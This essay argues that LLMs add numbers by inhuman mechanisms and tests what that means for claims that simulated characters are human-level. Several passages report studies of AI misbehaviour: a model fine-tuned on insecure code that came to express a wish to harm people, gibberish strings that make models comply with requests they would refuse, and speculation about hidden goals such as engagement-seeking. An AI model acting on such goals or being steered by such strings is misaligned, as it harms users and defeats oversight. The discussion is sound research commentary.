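| Full lookup table | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rounded total plus last digit | 541 | 40,501 |
| Schoolbook algorithm | 200 | 200 |

The middle method answers thousands of sums it has never stored, so it isn't memorisation. But it isn't a general algorithm either, because the number of facts it needs grows with the size of the numbers. This illustrates how the methods scale and doesn't describe how any real model stores its knowledge. A network might estimate size in a way that needs far less memory.

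Block suggested that a machine combining a smaller store of conversations with a set of tricks might do as well in the Turing test as most people, without being any smarter for it. His example of a trick was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words, so if someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind about him.

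His verdict doesn't transfer easily to arithmetic. ELIZA applies its rule for "father" whether or not the reply has anything to do with what the person meant. But adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives a last digit of 5, however long the numbers are. Claude 3.5 Haiku also used the component that applies this rule to work out the year in a journal citation, whereas an entry on Block's tape serves only the conversation it belongs to. The heuristics therefore look more like the unfamiliar methods of Block's Martians than like his tape, at least for sums of the size the model can handle. However, they lack the single procedure for sums of any size that a person who understands addition has.

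### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a more specific account of what Block called richness. They use studies of networks' internals to argue that a language model is not a real-world version of Block's machine. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and describe three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

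The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model links different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and is most active only when the bridge is involved. It also affects the output. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

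State-of-the-world understanding is a grasp of facts that link concepts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, including facts that change. Beckmann and Queloz rely here on Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the network's activations whether the square was empty or held a piece belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probes were nearly always right. When researchers edited this internal board, the network suggested moves that were legal only on the edited version.

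That is good causal evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but Vafa and colleagues got wrong boards from their Othello models, which suggests that the representation may be less complete than a player's. Beckmann and Queloz note that Othello-GPT also seems to use its internal board less late in the game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then.

The highest kind is principled understanding, in which a model replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. The example is Nanda and colleagues' small network, which first memorised its modular sums and then learned to add by rotation. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this satisfies the main conditions in philosophical accounts of explanatory understanding, because one compact circuit handles every case, including those outside the training set. The example is clear, but the network learned only one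 task, with a penalty on large weights that favoured compact solutions. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding "crystallised", meaning that training fixed it in place. They contrast it with "fluid" understanding, the ability to work out a new principle for a new problem.

### A committee of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that differ widely in quality and run side by side, with little central control. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one path raises the probability of sports in general, while another leads from his name to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary in expertise and seldom confer, and they don't conclude that language models understand as people do.

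Some support for this picture comes from an experiment that sorted a model's weights by how many inputs depend on them. Removing the weights that matter for only a few inputs suppressed the model's ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a supplied text largely survived. So general and narrow mechanisms can exist in the same network, and researchers can partly separate them.

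Models also sometimes have a good mechanism that a worse one overrides. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of syllogisms, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can overwhelm it. The model is more likely to accept the argument that all apples are fruits because they are edible fruits than an equally valid argument with absurd premises about apples and institutions. People make a similar error, which psychologists call belief bias, so the error alone does not show that the model reasons in an inhuman way.

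People use mixtures of methods too, as Robert Siegler found with children's arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for fewer principles that explain more. They draw this contrast between people and models from philosophical accounts of understanding, without testing it. A good test would be whether people who know the column method abandon their shortcuts when the shortcuts start to fail, and whether models do the same.

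### What sceptics make of the same facts

Several critics accept that models have learned useful procedures but deny that this amounts to intelligence. Beckmann and Queloz cite Melanie Mitchell, who describes models as combining heuristics; François Chollet, who refers to "program templates"; and Subbarao Kambhampati, who refers to procedural knowledge. All three object that a model applies what it learned in training and struggles to find a new principle on the spot. Beckmann and Queloz accept this as a limit on fluid understanding, but they argue that a stored procedure can still embody a grasp of structure.

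The critics' main evidence, from the ARC puzzles, has weakened. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in "Claude Opus 5", verified that the model scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the benchmark. This shows that the model can find the puzzles' rules, but not whether it does so by combining templates, so the argument about method remains open.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, examines the reasons behind slogans such as "stochastic parrots". Some of these reasons are sound. The basic training objective is next-token prediction, models have no bodies, and a deployed model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from its conversations. Lin rejects both the claim that such facts show models have no understanding at all and the claim that models think like humans. Lin argues that models have substantial competence at many tasks without an embodied, human-like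 mind, and that fluent prose is no evidence of beliefs or desires.

These reasons bear on whether a model has a mind like ours, but not on the narrower question of whether its heuristics amount to understanding addition, because they would apply equally to a network that had memorised every sum and to one that had learned a perfect algorithm. Mitchell, Chollet and Kambhampati do make a claim about the mechanism, and on this the two sides differ little. Both describe a store of learned procedures of mixed quality, but they disagree about whether the better ones should be called "understanding".

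### Inputs that nobody has tested

The mechanism matters in practice because two methods can agree on every input in a test and disagree on the next one. Shieber's guarantee depends on drawing test conversations at random from all the possible ones, but in real benchmarks people write the questions, which cover a small range of cases, and some may appear in the training data.

Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, first memorised its training questions and later switched to calculating the answers. A tester who used only those questions would have seen perfect scores throughout the switch and missed it.

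The same problem can arise without memorisation. Suppose one system uses the schoolbook algorithm, and another estimates the total to within 2 per cent, then picks the number closest to that estimate that has the right last digit. The largest sum of two numbers below 100 is 198, so the estimate is always off by less than 4. That is close enough to identify the correct total, so both systems get all 10,000 sums right.

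For 436 + 459, the true total is 895 and the estimate could be off by nearly 18, so the second system might answer 875, 885, 895, 905 or 915. No number of tests on small sums would reveal this. But someone who knew how the system worked and how accurate its estimate was could predict, without testing any large sums, that every total below 250 would be right and that errors of ten could begin above 250.

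## What inhuman mechanisms imply for claims that simulated characters are human-level

The claim that simulated characters are human-level often rests on the argument that, because people wrote the training text, a network that predicts it well must have rebuilt some of the thinking behind it. The addition experiments bear directly on this argument because the networks gave human answers by steps that people don't take. What this implies for the claim depends on how someone argues for it, and the best-known writers on the subject argue in quite different ways.

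### Laws of physics and the things they govern

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus compares a network trained on text to the laws of physics, which determine how rocks and people change from one moment to the next but are not themselves rocks or people. Similarly, the network supplies a rule for which token may come next, and the software applies it repeatedly. Characters are among the things that develop under this rule. They can vanish when the scene changes, and the network will just as readily produce a character with the opposite goals.

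Janus derives the "prediction orthogonality thesis" from this. A network trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability. That limit has no fixed relation to human ability. Janus also argues that a network could in principle learn more from a body of text than its most capable author knew, because the texts together reveal more about the world than any one of them does.

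One critic of Janus's essay complained that talk of simulation doesn't explain how a network works. If GPT-4 gives an odd answer, it doesn't help much to learn that it was simulating somebody who would give that answer. The objection is fair, because Janus's account identifies the simulated speaker but fits a network that adds by carrying as well as one that adds by estimating.

### Why predicting people might be harder than being one

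Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He rejects both "simulator" and "imitator" as descriptions of these models. He asks readers to imagine a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a network reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest of the line. Nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two very large primes on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it either.

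He also gives more ordinary cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports something the scientists didn't know before their experiment. An author may spend days on a paragraph, while the network gets one forward pass for each token. Predicting mistakes takes a different ability from making them. An actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce all their errors is not as error-prone as they are.

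Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Because the task is also different, he would be surprised if networks solved it by thinking as people do. The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 fits that expectation, but its inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin fits less well.

One commenter on the post considered how a network behaves when it can't make the prediction. The commenter's example was cryptographic hashes, which are easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into it. The same argument applies to the list of primes, where each line gives a product and then its two prime factors. Suppose the primes are small enough for the network to multiply but too large for it to recover from their product. To write a new line as a person would, the network would have to choose two primes, hold them in its activations, write their product,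 and then write the primes. Training doesn't reward this, because the product in a training line always comes from primes that somebody else chose. The network does best by spreading its probability over plausible digits. Sampling from it then gives a plausible product followed by two primes that almost certainly don't multiply to it.

A person making such a list would rarely make this mistake. The argument is theoretical, but it shows how a character could fail at something that is easy for people and that the network itself is capable of doing.

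Yudkowsky's conclusion about how networks think needs more support than his examples provide. A later reviewer of his *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that the argument is about the training task, whereas the title is about the trained network. A network trained to predict might still do so by imitating. A related post, *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023), distinguishes a model's cognition from its outputs, and tracing and intervention experiments can test this distinction.

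### Brains predict too

A commenter replying to Yudkowsky argues that his comparison doesn't make sense. Human brains work partly by reducing their errors in predicting sensory input. To do that perfectly, a brain would have to understand everything that can be understood about the observable universe, and the same is true of predicting the internet perfectly. The commenter mentions a friend whose work on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson required a human brain to model huge numbers of particle collisions. On this view, people and networks face the same kind of task but differ in their data, architecture and resource limits. Those differences could lead a network to think as a person would, or to use a very inhuman method to predict what a person would write.

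Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* makes a similar comparison using active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which organisms perceive and act to reduce the gap between what they predict and what they sense. It concludes that language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the result. Scott Alexander treats the matter as a confusion of levels in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that at the level where it is right to describe an AI as predicting the next token, it is also right to describe a person as predicting the next piece of sense data.

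These replies work at what Marr called the computational level. Even if brains and networks both predict, they may do it by different algorithms, so the replies don't make a network's way of adding any more human. But they do weaken the inference from "harder" to "inhuman". The network's particular limits, such as having nowhere to write a carry, better explain its odd way of adding.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being a human is not enough to solve the network's task. He was rebutting the argument that AIs trained on human text can't become smarter than the text. The commenter agreed that this argument fails, so the two disagree about much less than the title suggests.

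The commenter also distinguished random human errors from systematic ones. Random slips are unpredictable, so training doesn't push a network to predict them. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to go through the process that causes it, which is a reason to expect human-like steps in some places. For example, a network would predict a struggling pupil's homework better if it represented forgotten carries. But most published sums are correct, so training on ordinary text probably creates little pressure to represent such errors.

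### In order to predict people, or by predicting them

Another reply accepts most of Yudkowsky's position. Its author thinks of GPT as a predictor, and expects it to think in ways very unlike people and to become much smarter than them in the limit. But the author also raises a question that the training objective doesn't settle, which is whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say.

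The commenter suggests comparing two requests. In the first, the model predicts how a news story will turn out. In the second, it predicts the words of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second gives better forecasts, then some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

In a single forward pass, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by its own method, and the human-looking "95" is the result. When a model writes out a long sum column by column, the network instead predicts what a person doing column addition would write next, and the correct total follows from those predicted steps. Experiments on written reasoning found that models do use the intermediate numbers they have written, so the written steps are real thinking, although the network still adds each pair of digits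 in its own way.

The same commenter questioned how much a task's difficulty reveals about a system that performs it imperfectly. Suppose each player in rock paper scissors sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a program can win a third of its games without learning anything about codes. Likewise, perfect text prediction would require superhuman ability, but no network predicts text perfectly.

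### Reasoning about the assistant as if it were a person

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a network can simulate the Assistant character only by keeping a psychological model of it, including its preferences and intentions. Understanding the character's psychology should therefore help to predict what a chatbot does, even if it is a mistake to attribute a psychology to the network.

Proponents of these claims cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The model also began to express a wish to harm people. Writing insecure code and wishing harm have little in common, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. In GPT-4o, one feature that strongly controlled this change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Training seems to have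 moved the Assistant towards a type of character that the network had already learned.

The same researchers list examples of model behavior that doesn't look human. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its written reasoning, then replied that the equation was incorrect before correcting itself. Researchers have also used automatic search to find strings of apparent gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

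Marks and colleagues attribute all of this to a network that is trying to portray the Assistant and failing. For 3 + 5, they suggest the network combined two incompatible ideas of the character, someone who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and someone who is knowledgeable. They compare using the gibberish strings to getting a story's author drunk to change how a character behaves. Their theory predicts human-like intentions, carried out only as well as the network is able.

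This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter can attribute any inhuman error to poor execution. Text that served some purpose other than portraying the character would undermine the theory. Marks and colleagues give the example of an author who hides coded messages in the numbers a character mentions.

Views differ on whether the Assistant's psychology could explain everything a chatbot does. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth", named after a fictional tentacled monster, in which the network has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask it could take off. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In an intermediate view, the network has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to run, and this mechanism could pursue a crude goal that none of the characters shares, such as keeping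 users engaged.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to choose between these views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails, and they cut the message off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time, although it was writing as the user and not the Assistant. Before its later training, the network usually gave each result about half the probability across many versions of the test. The network might have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences might leak into other voices. The researchers don't think their evidence settles the matter.

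Whether a network calculates like a person and whether it has aims of its own are separate questions. The addition circuit does arithmetic in a strange way, but it has no goals, so it is not evidence of a shoggoth behind the character. An operating system can also add numbers in a way that no clerk would recognise, without having goals.

### A bookkeeper and a million pounds

Suppose that a network trained only to predict text continues a story about Ruth, who has been a bookkeeper for thirty years. A trainee asks her for 48 + 27. Ruth answers 75 and explains that 8 and 7 make 15, so you put down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to the 4 and the 2. She does the same for every pair of two-digit numbers in the story and is always right.

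Then she has to add the stock in two warehouses:

£482,763.51 + £517,236.49

Every column adds up to 9 except the last, where 1 and 9 make 10. That sends a carry through all the columns, and the total is £1,000,000.00. If the second figure were one penny lower, there would be no carry and the total would be £999,999.99, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last column.

A real bookkeeper would start with the pence and carry eight times, and the eighth carry would be no harder than the first. If the story gives Ruth's total without her working, the network has to write the first digit before any of the others. In Wen and colleagues' account of noisy carries in Qwen3-4B, the quantity that determines that digit is 1 for the real sum and 0.99999999 for a sum one penny lower. The typical noise is about 0.05, far larger than that difference, so by their formula the network would get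 the first digit right only about half the time.

Nobody seems to have tested this sum, and other models may handle carries differently. A model might also get the answer right for a poor reason, such as a preference for round numbers in stories. But Ruth's case is realistic enough to test four common inferences.

### "The characters are human-level because the network rebuilt human thinking"

Ruth's answer of 75 is correct however the network reached it, but the evidence from addition casts doubt on the "because" in her explanation. Two of the models in the arithmetic experiments, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were trained only to predict text, and neither followed the schoolbook method. If Ruth's network is like them, it gets 75 from rules about remainders and approximate sizes. Her explanation would then be a prediction of what a bookkeeper would say, unconnected to how the network got 75.

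Someone who believes that Ruth is human-level must instead show it by testing what she can do. This weakens the argument, because the claim that the model rebuilt human thinking was supposed to cover the cases nobody had tested.

The story may still be right about other parts of Ruth. The evidence in Marks and colleagues mostly concerns traits, such as malice or flattery, and suggests that networks represent a trait in much the same way whether it belongs to the Assistant or to a person in a book. So a reader who knows what honest people are like might correctly predict that Ruth will refuse to falsify an invoice, and still be badly wrong about which sums she will get right. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence could be biased, because representations learned from human text may be easier for researchers to interpret, and so to find, than those the network developed later.

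### "Characters can't exceed people, because they only imitate them"

This inference holds only if Ruth inherits human limits along with human methods. If the network ran a copy of a bookkeeper's procedure, it would presumably tire of long columns and forget carries about as often as a bookkeeper does. The network's own procedure isn't tied to human limits in this way, which removes one reason to expect a human-level ceiling.

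Even without that, imitation doesn't necessarily limit a character to human-level performance. Suppose the bookkeepers in the training text get a certain kind of sum right 95 times in 100, and their mistakes are scattered over many different wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated predictor gives the right total a 95 per cent probability. If the software samples from those probabilities, Ruth makes a mistake in 5 sums out of 100, as often as the bookkeepers do. If it always picks the most probable answer, she never makes one. She then outperforms everyone whose work the network learned from, although the network has learned nothing they didn't collectively write down.

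In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one reader argued that a network trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human and lose badly to a chess program. Another pointed out that some game records give the result before the moves. A good enough predictor might therefore play White better than the people in the records did if the text began by saying that White wins. The second reader was describing what the training objective allows, and didn't claim that any existing network does this.

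Inhuman mechanisms remove a reason to expect Ruth's abilities to be limited to human level, but they don't show that she exceeds people. She may well do worse than any clerk with a pencil on the warehouse sum. Evidence that she exceeds people would have to come from her results on tasks that bookkeepers fail.

### "Characters that match people on the tests will match them elsewhere"

An employer who watches a real bookkeeper do a few two-digit sums and hears her explain the carry can safely trust her with the larger sums in the warehouse accounts. Her explanation describes the procedure she will use, and that procedure works for any number of columns.

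That support is missing in Ruth's case, because the network doesn't add two-digit numbers by the method she describes, and the method it does use may not extend to eight columns. An inhuman mechanism weakens this inference more than the other three, and people rely on it whenever they trust a chatbot with a task because it did well on an easier one.

The mistakes should look different too. If a person forgets one carry in the warehouse sum, the columns to the right of the mistake are noughts and the rest stay at 9, because none of them adds up to 10. Forgetting the carry into the hundreds of pounds, for example, gives £999,900.00. A network that guesses each carry separately could write a nought with a nine somewhere to its right, as in £990,999.00. A human reader who checks only for familiar kinds of slip might not know how to interpret that.

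A wrong total can also lead to later errors. In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter summarised the researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a network drifts away from human text as it generates more of its own. In their example, ChatGPT is analysing a chess game, writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then treats the capture as a fact. Ruth would similarly base the rest of her annual accounts on the first total she wrote. Another reader replied that people also make mistakes while thinking and go back to correct them, and that a model can do the same if it gets the chance. The examples come from 2023, and later models are much better at checking their work.

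When Ruth makes a mistake, the network may be simulating a bookkeeper's error, or it may be unable to do the sum. Janus offers the analogy of a machine that turns a picture into a window on a parallel world. If the people in the window do something foolish, the natural next step is to try a picture more likely to contain clever people. Similarly, we can replace Ruth with a careful auditor, then with a professor of mathematics. If the total becomes right, the network could do the sum and was simulating a bookkeeper's mistake. If every character gets the same sum wrong, the limit is probably in the network.

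Ruth's success on short sums is better evidence that she will succeed on long ones when the story shows her working. If she says each column aloud, starting with "1 and 9 make 10, nought down, carry 1", each step needs only a small sum and a carry that is already on the page. Her procedure then resembles a real bookkeeper's at the level of the written steps. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because the network may write a step without using it.

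### "Such an alien method must belong to a superhuman predictor"

An inhuman mechanism isn't necessarily more capable than a human one. The network's method for Ruth's two-digit sums gives the same answers as a bookkeeper's, and its handling of carries would probably do worse on the warehouse figures. Inhuman thinking also doesn't show that a network has mastered a task harder than being human. Yudkowsky argues the converse, that such a task would tend to produce inhuman thinking. A network can end up with strange arithmetic simply because it has nowhere to write down intermediate steps.

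Yudkowsky wrote in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that GPT-4 was not as smart as a human in many ways. The commenter who compared brains with predictors warned against ranking systems by single abilities. A phone can store a random number 50,000 digits long, which no person can remember, but nobody takes this as a sign of a superior mind.

The network behind Ruth may still be superhuman in narrow respects. It can attempt an eight-digit total in a single forward pass, which very few people could do in their heads even slowly, and it can voice an auditor, a poet or a plumber as easily as a bookkeeper. The same commenter called GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it models the writing of all humanity, but added that it needs far more examples than a person to learn a pattern. Both observations are based on performance, so they would hold even if the network turned out to add numbers the way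 people do.

### When the training goes beyond text

Ruth's network has only learned to predict text. The assistants people use are trained further, often partly by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries a task and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. The score need not depend on what a person would have written.

Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained only by reinforcement learning, starting from random weights, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. So when a language model trained partly by reinforcement learning outperforms human experts, that result alone doesn't show whether imitation can produce superhuman characters, because the reinforcement learning may have been responsible for all of the gain, some of it, or very little.

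Researchers disagree about how much this phase of training adds. One view is that it mainly brings out abilities the network already had from reading. For example, a network that has read both good and bad code can write either, and later training makes it choose the good code more often. Marks and colleagues cite one study supporting this view, in which language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their training text, and one against it, in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. They expect the view to become less accurate as developers do more of this training, although they hadn't noticed the Assistant becoming less person-like during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

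A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* concluded in 2024 that the capabilities of a model trained only on human text had become an academic question. That is largely right for predicting what the next commercial model can do. The question matters more for the claim that simulated characters are human-level, because people usually make that claim on the grounds that the characters come from human text, and each round of training on something else weakens that reason.

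If developers trained Ruth's network further by rewarding correct totals, it might learn to write out the columns before giving the answer, since in one open model, Olmo-3, written steps produced a significant gain only after a training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Ruth would probably then get the million pounds right. But the training would have rewarded correct totals whether or not any bookkeeper would have worked that way, so her success would be little evidence of what the network had learned by imitation. To find that out, a researcher would have to give the same sum to the network from before this further training.
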